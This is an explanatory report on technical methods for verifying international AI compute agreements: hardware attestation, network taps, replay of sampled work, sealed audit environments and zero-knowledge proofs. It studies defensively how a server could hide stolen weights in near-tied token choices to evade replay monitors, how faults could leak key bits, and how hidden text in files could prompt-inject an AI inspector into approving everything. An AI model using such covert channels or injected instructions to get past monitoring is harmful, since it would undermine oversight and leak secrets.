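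Someone may also extract a key from a genuine chip. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which intercepts data between a processor and its memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys from protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. They also showed that a stolen key could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD do not design these protections to withstand attackers with physical access, but in verification the prover owns the machine and so normally has that access.

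Baker and colleagues would address the problem of suppliers by having many experts examine open chip designs and by scanning finished chips to compare them with the published design. Such scans are not yet a reliable test. Guards, cameras and tamper-proof cases would make it harder to extract keys. Cankaya is more pessimistic and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states could both trust. In that view, attestation can add some protection but should never be the only safeguard. Attestation is more useful against a customer who rents accelerators over the internet and never touches them.

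Security features in chips can also interfere with network taps. Normally, an operator that encrypts its internal traffic holds the keys and can decrypt old recordings for an audit. A trusted execution environment hides those keys from the operator by design, which may make it impossible to match the recordings to declared work. Cankaya points out that most frontier AI hardware does not yet encrypt traffic between accelerators, but Nvidia plans to encrypt more of it. An agreement might therefore have to require unencrypted traffic on the tapped links, which would remove a protection that some customers want.

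### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose moving the monitoring out of the accelerator and into a separate chip. Their system, FlexHEG, has two main parts. The separate chip, called a guarantee processor, monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them from tampering.

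In the more ambitious versions, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator. It could log work for a later audit or block work that breaks a rule. The parties could update the rules as AI changes, and both could inspect the design. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator, experts have a better chance of examining it fully. The accelerator could remain a commercial product that neither side has to trust completely.

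Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with network taps because both intercept data outside the accelerator. They add that the strongest versions would take longer to introduce than a tap on an existing cable because they would need new hardware next to the chip. The parties would still have to trust the factory that made the guarantee processor. The Secure Gateway Device avoids this by letting each side check the other's processor, but it monitors a whole data centre and cannot show what a single accelerator is doing.

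A FlexHEG that can block work creates a different kind of intrusion, because whoever controls its rules could shut down a rival's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A version that only keeps records would be easier to accept, but governments could respond only after a violation had begun.

### Pilots and hostile testing

Most of these designs still need experiments on real hardware. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation in its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, and is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and tap design. One of its experiments tests whether passive splitters work on today's fastest links under realistic conditions, which is the main uncertainty about backend taps. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of tap, relays Amodo's status report on the 17 strands of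 engineering that the approach requires. Amodo rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

Lucid Computing's testbed consists of racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The government-funded team that attacks it also decides how to run the tests, and publishes the results even when a mechanism fails. This independence matters because a company that sells verification equipment has little reason to look for the equipment's worst flaws. A state that wanted to cheat could build its own copy of the equipment and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. Public tests can find some of those attacks first, but Cankaya notes that the real system would also need several layers of defence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them at once.

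## Recomputing a sample of the work

A network tap records a cluster's inputs and outputs, but not how the computers turned one into the other. To check that, the verifier has a sample of the work run again, which researchers call replay. If the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input, the prover has almost certainly described that piece of work accurately. Replay is the main test for subgoal 1A.

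### One replay, step by step

Suppose the random sample includes a chatbot's answer. The prover supplies the prompt, the answer, the model's weights and the settings. The sealed computers first check these against the hashes.

The settings matter because a language model chooses its words partly at random. For each position in the answer, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Many systems then add a random number to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. A second run with the same seed and the same scores will therefore pick the same tokens. The replay goes like this:

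1. Load the weights and settings, including the seed.
2. Feed in the prompt and the claimed answer together.
3. At each position, calculate the scores for the next token and add the random numbers.
4. Check whether the token with the highest total is the one in the claimed answer.

Feeding in the claimed answer keeps one mismatch from affecting later comparisons. If the model instead generated a new answer and chose "large" where the original had "big", every later word might change too. Feeding in the answer is also faster, because the computer can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

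### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 twice, so both fours disappear. In the second, 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits than this, but they add up billions of products for every token.

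An accelerator divides each long sum among many small processors, and its software chooses the fastest way to divide it. That choice depends on how many requests the accelerator processes together (the batch size), which rises and falls with the number of people using the service. Different generations of accelerator also group the additions differently.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason that the same question gets different answers. The lab asked a model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

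The differences in the underlying numbers are tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in models that turn a text into a list of numbers, batch size shifted those numbers by about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit. A shift that small changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. But after one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that this can affect accuracy in reasoning models.

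*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates these predictable differences from true randomness. Some software lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so nobody can repeat the result reliably. In Cankaya's inference tests, this happened only in certain routines for unpacking compressed weights, and the prover could record the cause of every other difference.

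### Allowing for small differences

A verifier can accept that honest runs differ slightly and look for differences that are too large. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each claimed token fell short of winning:

gap = highest total in the replay − total for the claimed token.

Suppose "Queens" has the highest total in the replay, 5.5, and "New" has 5.4. If the recorded answer contains "New", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains "Paris", with a total of 1.2, the gap is 4.3, almost certainly too large for rounding to explain. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

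Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups per model. In five set-ups the prover was honest but used different accelerators or software, and in the other four it broke the declared settings. When the prover was honest, more than 98 per cent of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. When a prover secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run, 300 tokens were enough to tell it from an honest one almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's short-term memory to 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

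The method was weaker when the verifier had to accept several kinds of accelerator as legitimate. With the 30-billion-weight model, it could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting, although it could when both sides used the same equipment. The method could also produce many false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues judged their detectors with a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent, which would allow 108 false alarms a day if the verifier made 10,800 checks. A verifier could set a stricter threshold, but would then need more tokens for each decision.

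A second method, Activation-DiFR, has the prover save a compressed copy of the model's internal values as it runs. Two tokens are then enough to detect the 4-bit compression. But a dishonest prover could write any text, run the declared model over it and save matching values, so the verifier would still need Token-DiFR to establish that the model had generated the text.

### Stolen weights in ordinary answers

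Tolerating small mismatches leaves room for hidden messages. If two tokens are nearly tied, an attacker who controls the server can output the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies how fast an attacker could smuggle out a model's weights this way.

In this design, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random subset. For each position, the server works out which tokens an honest run could plausibly have produced. If there are A such tokens, a thief who wants to avoid suspicion can send at most log₂ A bits at that position, which is zero when only one token is plausible. Tokens that look implausible under the seed count as suspicious if they still have a fairly high score, and as dangerous otherwise.

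Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, they limited the leak to under 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, with about a terabyte of outgoing text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false positive rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a difference that matters a great deal at this scale.

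A larger service would leak faster. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is about 0.09 bits, close to the 0.1 bits per token in the earlier example, in which a cheat with 200,000 accelerators stole a one-terabyte model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the thief cannot use any other route, alter the logs or predict which answers the server will replay.

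### Reproducing every bit

If replays match exactly, the thief has no near-ties to exploit. Cankaya shows that ordinary inference software can already produce exact matches, without slowing down, if it avoids the unpredictable routines and the prover records five things:

- the type of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that the service uses
- how the prover divided the model among accelerators
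- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it usually adds one whole number per step. If the accelerator processes new prompts and continues old answers in the same step, the prover also has to record their lengths. The other users' words made no difference in Cankaya's experiments, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that they can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

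Accelerators of the same type gave identical results, and Nvidia's H100 and H200 matched each other. The older A100 rounded differently from both. A verifier that refuses to use the prover's chips needs another way to reproduce their rounding, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates it on ordinary processors. In one test with a model of 4 billion weights, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. Its main failure was on the H100 with inputs of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's library used an undocumented routine and 37.9 per cent of the values in one step differed. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

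Exact replay can also expose extra work. If the prover reports a batch of eight requests but runs nine, the rounding will often change. Sometimes it won't, because neighbouring batch sizes can give the same result, and batch size made no difference for prompts above about 4,000 tokens. A verifier who replayed A100 work on an H100 and allowed for small differences would miss the ninth request, because switching accelerators changes the numbers about as much as adding a request does.

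### The cost of deterministic software

The prover can avoid recording batch sizes by using software that always adds in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of routine that add up long lists to work this way. Ordinary software might divide a list of 1,000 items equally among four free processors, while the new routines always cut it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many processors are free. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

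Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20 per cent of the speed of matrix multiplication. The whole server slowed down more, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests, although Cankaya cites the 20 per cent as a general loss of throughput. LMSYS reduced the slowdown from 62 to 34 per cent in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Thinking Machines has since brought it below 5 per cent, according to *Native Interaction Models* (2026).

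The Chinese company DeepSeek uses similar software for its V4 models. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) explains that DeepSeek wanted identical results for debugging and for the later stages of training. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal, and as negligible for the routines that generate answers token by token. If developers adopt such software for their own reasons, exact replay will require little extra from them.

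The verifier also loses a way to detect an extra request in a batch, because the request no longer changes the rounding of the others. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require routines that remain sensitive to whatever the verifier wants to check.

Feeding in the whole answer at once is also harder when the replay must match exactly, because accelerators normally use different routines to process a prompt and to generate an answer, and these routines round differently. *Native Interaction Models* describes how Thinking Machines made the results match by always processing the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens.

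### What the verifier can afford

The share of the prover's work that a verifier can check is

share checked = r / k,

where r is the size of the replay cluster relative to the prover's, and k is the cost of a replay relative to the original computation. Suppose the replay cluster has 1 per cent of the prover's computing power, and each replay costs ten times as much as the original because the verifier's chips have to imitate the prover's. The verifier can then check 0.01 / 10, or one computation in a thousand.

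| Size of replay cluster | Cost of a replay | Share checked | False records that give a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as the original | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1% | 10 times the original | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 times the original | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For the example fleet of 200,000 accelerators, a 1 per cent replay cluster would have the computing power of 2,000 accelerators and, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $35 million a year. If each replay took ten times as much computing as the original request, the cluster could replay 17 million of the fleet's 17 billion daily requests, compared with 10,800 in Cankaya's example. A cheat would then have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after 3,000 bad requests, instead of after 4.7 million. However, even if honest work failed only once in 4 million replays, there would be about four false alarms a day.

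A verifier that only wants to catch a prover falsifying 0.1 per cent of its records needs about 3,000 replays a day. Cankaya estimates the cost of replaying 3,200 requests a day on ordinary processors, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At 6,000 tokens a request, that takes

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations,

or about three high-end server processors running all day. Imitating the accelerator's rounding would probably multiply this by at least ten, to about 30 processors. With ten times as many batches and much longer requests, the estimate rises to about 2,750 processors. Nobody has measured these costs on a large model.

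Processing a whole answer at once reduces the total work by less than three- to fivefold, because the original run already processed the prompt this way. In the usage data that Cankaya cites, the average request has a prompt of 5,400 tokens and an answer of 600. If each answer token originally took four times as much work as a prompt token, the original run took as much work as processing 5,400 + 4 × 600 = 7,800 prompt tokens. The replay takes as much work as processing 6,000, which is 23 per cent less.

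### Replaying training

Replaying a whole training run takes too long, so the verifier reruns only part of it. During training, the prover regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training, and gives the verifier its hash. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the first, and reruns the training on the recorded data. The result should match the second checkpoint.

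*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) laid out an early version of this for large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer would keep enough records to show inspectors how its training had produced that snapshot. These records required a new form of proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues had introduced in 2021 as a way to show that someone had carried out the training behind a model. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from building up a secret stock. More recent designs rely less on the chips. Cankaya suggests, as one possible rule, that developers give hashes of all checkpoints and the training data between them to at least one independent body.

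Each check of a training run takes a lot of computation. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 accelerators for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, which makes 2,160 intervals. A replay cluster of 100 equally efficient accelerators needs 100 hours to rerun one interval, so it can check 21 of them during the run. If the developer broke the rules in 5 per cent of the intervals, the verifier would have a 66 per cent chance of catching it. If replays took ten times as much computation, the verifier could check only two intervals, and the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

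Saving checkpoints more often improves the odds. With one every six minutes, even the less efficient cluster could check 21 of the shorter intervals, which would restore the 66 per cent chance if the violations still affected 5 per cent of them. But the developer would need more storage. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take 14 terabytes, so hourly checkpoints would fill about 30 petabytes and six-minute ones about 300. At the disk prices in the earlier storage estimate, the cost would rise from roughly €0.5 million to €5.4 million.

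Exact matching matters more in training than in inference, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so rounding differences can build up. It is also harder to achieve, partly because some common routines for calculating how to adjust the weights add numbers in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one widely used alternative avoids this but needs 40 per cent more operations. A small replay cluster must also combine its results in the same order as the thousands of accelerators in the original run.

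Researchers have so far shown exact or near-exact repetition mainly on small models. Xia and colleagues' 2,100 exact reruns used models of up to 7 billion weights. LMSYS trained an 8-billion-weight model twice with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and got identical progress curves. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes software that made the numbers in training match those in inference bit for bit on a 1.7-billion-weight model. None of these tests involved a rival trying to cheat or a cluster of frontier size.

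### Amodo's pilot

Amodo's pilot combines replay with network taps and is at an early stage. It uses H200 accelerators, which is convenient because Cankaya's results suggest that a verifier could replay the rack's work on H100s and expect every bit to match.

The pilot could help most by measuring how often honest work fails a replay when the records come from a real network, with lost packets and incomplete logs. By the 3/n rule, 12 million replays without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that honest work fails fewer than 1 in 4 million replays. At the example fleet's rate of about 85,000 requests per accelerator per day, a rack of 32 would produce 12 million answers in four and a half days. To replay them all in that time, the verifier would need nearly as much computing power as the rack itself.

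## Examining confidential data without releasing it

A replay needs confidential data that the prover will not send to the verifier, and the verifier cannot rely on a replay run only on the prover's machines. One solution is a sealed audit environment on the prover's premises, in which several computers, each trusted by a different party, examine the data. This environment is still only a design. The other solution is a zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover does the work alone and produces mathematical evidence that the result is correct. Such proofs already work, but only recently became fast enough to consider for large models.

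### One challenge through the audit environment

Cankaya's design puts at least three small clusters of computers inside the prover's data centre, each cut off from outside networks. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Suppose the verifier wants to check one answer from a chatbot:

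1. The verifier sends the answer's hash down a one-way optical fibre. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The prover watches the fibre through splitters in case any light comes back.
2. The prover feeds in the matching data and the settings for the replay. Splitters deliver an identical copy to each cluster.
3. Each cluster carries out the replay and checks the result against the agreed rules.
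4. The clusters compare verdicts. If these differ, no verdict comes out and the two sides investigate.
5. If the verdicts agree, the result leaves through a relay like the one in the Secure Gateway Device, and splitters show it to both sides.

Replays need fast accelerators, which are too complex for even a single government to be sure they haven't been sabotaged. Cankaya therefore proposes giving each party a simple, trusted computer to check the work of a fast, untrusted one. The simple computer sends the inputs to the fast one but withholds the claimed result and makes the comparison itself, so a sabotaged accelerator can't fake a match by copying that result. The quicker kind of replay can't withhold the claimed answer, because it uses that answer as an input. In Cankaya's example, the simple computer instead withholds a set of the model's internal values, which the prover would also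 have to record.

Because the verdicts must agree, the prover's cluster could block an unfavorable verdict by returning a different one. But the verifier would notice that a verdict was missing, and the verdict from the third party's cluster would help show which of the other two clusters was wrong.

The closest existing system that Cankaya found is TrustGuard. It uses a small device that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results match. The prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but it relies on a single trusted device, which rival states do not have.

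### What a deliberate fault can leak

The verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets, so a malicious cluster might try to leak them. It cannot add anything to the verdict, but it can block the verdict by disagreeing with the other clusters. For example, the verifier could program it to disagree whenever the first bit of an encryption key is 1, so that a missing verdict would reveal that bit.

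Cankaya's agreed limit on faults works as a budget of one bit per fault, but a fault can reveal more than that if the verifier can see which check failed. With 10,800 checks a day and at most one fault, there are 10,801 possible outcomes, which can convey

log₂ 10,801 ≈ 13.4 bits.

Ten faults a day could convey about 112 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit key in three days. If the clusters released only one verdict for the whole day, they could leak at most one bit a day, so leaking the key would take at least 256 days. But the verifier would no longer learn which check had failed, and honest checks would have to fail extremely rarely, since one failure would make the whole day's verdict a failure.

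### How slow a leak has to be

A limit on the speed of leaks protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take

10^12 × 8 / 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds, or about 250 years.

At 1,000 bits per second, a page describing a better training method, perhaps 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds to transmit. A customer's 16-character password would take about an eighth of a second.

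MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits a second on the prover's own servers, where the worry is that the prover will smuggle out a secretly trained model. In the audit environment, verifier-controlled machines work directly on weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Preventing such small leaks is more practical there because the environment may need only three racks. Even if these cost $4 million each, they would add 0.4 per cent to the cost of the 800-rack site in the earlier example.

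A company with many data centres would have to choose where to put its audit environments. If every site had one, no confidential data would have to leave the building, but each environment would be another place where data could leak. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but the company would have to send its data to them. Cankaya leaves open both this choice and how to power the environments securely.

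### AI inspectors that answer in one word

A replay can show which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer helped someone plan a cyberattack. To check that, the clusters could run an AI model that reads the data and assesses it. Rowstron (2026) built an inspector of this kind for private files, described in *Agentic Witnessing*.

The owner of the files hashes all of them first, so that it cannot change any during the audit. The verifier's own AI model breaks a broad question into small ones. The inspector searches and reads the files, and answers each small question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output, and the verifier never sees the inspector's reasons. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so a budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits per session. Four sessions could still reveal a 256-bit key, so the owner would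 need a budget that covers repeated audits.

Rowstron tested the inspector on the code of 21 published computer science projects, treating the code as private. On whether the code implemented the system in the published paper, the verdict was yes for 18 projects, partly for two and no for one. In the last case, an AI coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons. Rowstron then repeated the audits with the wrong paper for each project, and all 21 verdicts were no. In the first round, each audit covered five broad questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 small questions in total.

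The inspector was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. On the three questions of this kind, 18 of the 63 verdicts changed between the two rounds, although the code was the same. The coding tool disagreed with 11 of the original verdicts. In one case, the inspector had mistaken the project's main language for Python and missed its tests. The tool's agreement with the other verdicts is weak confirmation because both systems used Google's Gemini models, and Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand.

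The prototype also lacked the sealed hardware the design depends on. Rowstron emulated the secure chip and sent file contents to Gemini over the internet, which no rival state would accept.

Prompt injection is harder to fix. The owner can hide text in a file instructing the inspector to approve everything. Rowstron cannot reliably prevent this, and relies instead on a signed record of what the inspector read, which might support a later lawsuit. But the full record is encrypted so that only the owner can read it, and rival governments may have no court that both would obey. Running the inspector on three clusters would not help much. The hidden text would probably fool all three if they used the same AI model. Different models would sometimes disagree on borderline questions, and each disagreement would count as a fault.

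### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

With a zero-knowledge proof, no machine belonging to the verifier handles the secret data. The prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is an agreed computation, x is a public input and y is a public output. For a language model, w includes the weights and every intermediate value. In outline, the proof works like this:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights.
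2. It runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to that record.
3. The rules of the computation become equations that the record must satisfy.
4. Random numbers that the prover could not predict determine where to test the equations.
5. The prover answers with masked values, which the verifier can check without seeing the record.

A few tests are enough because the equations involve polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the verifier picks one of 2 × 10^37 possible points at random, the chance that a false record passes is at most 10^9 / (2 × 10^37), or 5 × 10^-29. The test will almost certainly expose a single wrong value among billions within one computation, whereas sampling a service's requests can easily miss a single bad one.

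The verifier usually still sees the prompt and the answer. Under an agreement, the prover would probably want to hide these too and prove that they match a network tap's hashes, which would take extra work. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and attention heads, because the equations depend on it. Cankaya cites one system that hides everything about the architecture except its approximate scale, but that system works only for a type of image-recognition network.

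Another difficulty is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators round fractions. Most provers therefore prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system of this kind, in which the copy's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A verifier that checked recorded traffic against such a copy would often find mismatches in an honest record. A company could avoid this by serving the whole-number copy, but its users would get a slightly less accurate model.

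### How fast the proofs have become

According to Cankaya, the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 accelerator to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights and works on a model about 30 times larger than zkLLM's. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

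| System | Model and length of text | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The times come from different hardware, and the systems prove different things. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof confirms only the single most likely token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Sable covers every token in a reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But its proofs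 reveal some of the model's internal values, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights. Producing that many would take about two days at 10,800 proofs a day.

Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values, and the verifier follows a random path from one output back to the input, checking each value along the way. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the method reveals the values on the path, and its formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model that behaves very differently, so a slightly altered model might go undetected.

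*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random pieces of the original computation, including its rounding, so the company doesn't have to serve a whole-number copy. Song is an independent researcher with no connection to Anthropic. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves a sample of the computation, layer by layer, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

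### Proofs about training

Training is much harder to prove, because each step includes the backward pass and updating the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 100,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, one step would take 2.8 years to prove on the same equipment. Sampling would reduce the number of steps to prove, but each one would still take as long.

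Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score. This could help with subgoal 1B, for example by showing that a committed model passed a safety test, but the proof does not show how the developer trained the model. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor could not safely reuse them for the next model.

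Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They added up measurements of separate operations and have not measured a complete proof.

### Sampling and the cost of context

If the verifier needs only a few thousand checks a day, even a very slow proof might be affordable. Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computation as the original work. The example fleet of 200,000 accelerators handles 17 billion requests a day with about 6,000 tokens each, or 10^14 tokens in total. Proving 3,000 of those tokens would take

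3,000 × 1 million / 10^14 = 0.003 per cent

of the fleet's computing power, or about six accelerators.

This calculation leaves out the context. A language model calculates each token from all the tokens before it, and a cheat could falsify the stored results of that earlier work. A full proof for one token therefore has to cover everything that came before. If a token in the average answer has 5,700 tokens before it, the cost becomes

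3,000 × 5,700 × 1 million / 10^14 = 17 per cent

of the fleet, or about 34,000 accelerators. No company would accept that.

Sampled proofs have become practical because overhead has fallen. At FlashProve's overhead of 95 times the original computation, the same 3,000 proofs would need about three accelerators. This assumes that longer texts would not raise the overhead much, since FlashProve has so far handled only 1,024 tokens at a time. Sable has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Once the prover has proved the context, proving the rest of the answer takes comparatively little computation, so it makes sense to prove whole replies instead of single tokens.

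In tests on small models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that context length affected proving time much more than weight precision did. Developers therefore cannot avoid the proving time added by long contexts just by compressing the weights.

### Choosing between them

| | Audit environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per check | One to ten times the original, on each of three clusters | About 40 to 95 times the original in the best recent systems |
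| Who handles the secrets | Sealed clusters, including one the verifier trusts | Only the prover |
| What both sides must trust | Simple optical parts, shielding and guards | Cryptography and the proof software |
| Judging what a text means | Possible with an AI inspector | Would also require a proof of the inspector's work |
| Readiness | Design only | Working prototypes for inference, but far too slow for frontier training |

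Computing costs are unlikely to be the deciding factor. At Sable's price, 10,800 proofs a day would cost about $700 a day. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with the cost of the fleet.

The proofs require less trust. The prover does not have to let a rival's computer near its data, and anyone can check a proof later without the weights, so a verifier could show it to other governments. The software still needs scrutiny because, according to Solberg, FlashProve's designers used the proof checker Lean to prove its protocol secure but have only tested the programs that implement it.

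Failed proofs can also leak information. Song shows that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest prover from completing a proof, the pattern of failures gradually reveals something about the hidden data. A proof system may therefore need a fault budget too.

The audit environment is more flexible than proofs. It can replay the model that the company actually served, rerun training steps and apply new rules as the agreement changes. Cankaya's draft treats it as the main plan and proofs as the alternative if they mature. The draft bases its estimates of proof overhead on zkLLM, so the newer proof systems make proofs look considerably better, at least for inference.

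An agreement could start with audit environments and add proofs later. The verifier would keep the hashes and the prover would keep the data, so they could recheck old samples with a better proof system. Anyone who forged a verdict today would risk having the later check expose it.

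## Ruling out training on hardware that serves users

Replays and proofs show what a computation was, but a verifier does not always need to know that. Suppose an agreement's only rule is that certain chips may run models but not train them. The two sides could alter the data centre so that it still serves users well but trains models extremely slowly. The verifier would then mainly need to check that the alterations stay in place.

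The AI Futures Project proposes such a scheme in Plan A, its slowdown scenario. It removes the fast network between racks, caps the slower one, periodically wipes the racks' memory, and replays a sample of their output to check it against a list of approved models and software.

How much the scheme has to slow training depends on how many chips a state could hide. The project estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power. If the scheme covered all other chips, a 1,000-fold slowdown would leave them about as useful for training as a hidden 0.1 per cent, and a 70-fold slowdown would match a hidden 1.4 per cent. Slowing the declared chips much further would achieve little, because a state that cheated would train on its hidden chips instead. The required slowdown is smaller for a state that owns only part of the world's chips.

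### Removing the fast network

In a large training run, many copies of the model work through different parts of the data at once. At each step, each copy computes adjustments to the weights, and the copies have to combine these adjustments before they continue. Copies that serve users don't have to combine anything, because each one answers prompts independently of the others.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much communication it takes to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one list of adjustments to the weights takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy of the model has to send about 134 gigabytes a second and receive as much. A rack of 72 accelerators serving the same model produces at most about 720,000 tokens a second, which is 1.4 megabytes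 a second at two bytes per token. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication as serving users.

The bandwidth limit has to go at the edge of the rack. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips inside a server exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, so traffic within a server is a poor way to tell the two apart. Inspectors would have the prover unplug the backend cables that join the racks. They would also cap the frontend network's bandwidth, which might otherwise be high enough to carry the training traffic.

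Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second per rack, and a developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights. In 8-bit form, one update takes up a terabyte, so sending it takes

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes a second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

If the computation for each step takes ten seconds, ordinary training becomes about 10,000 times slower.

A slow cable can limit how much data leaves without relying on software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that this limit holds even when security protocols fail. MIRI also considers chips with one model's weights built into the metal, which could run only that model, but developers change their models too often for that to be practical.

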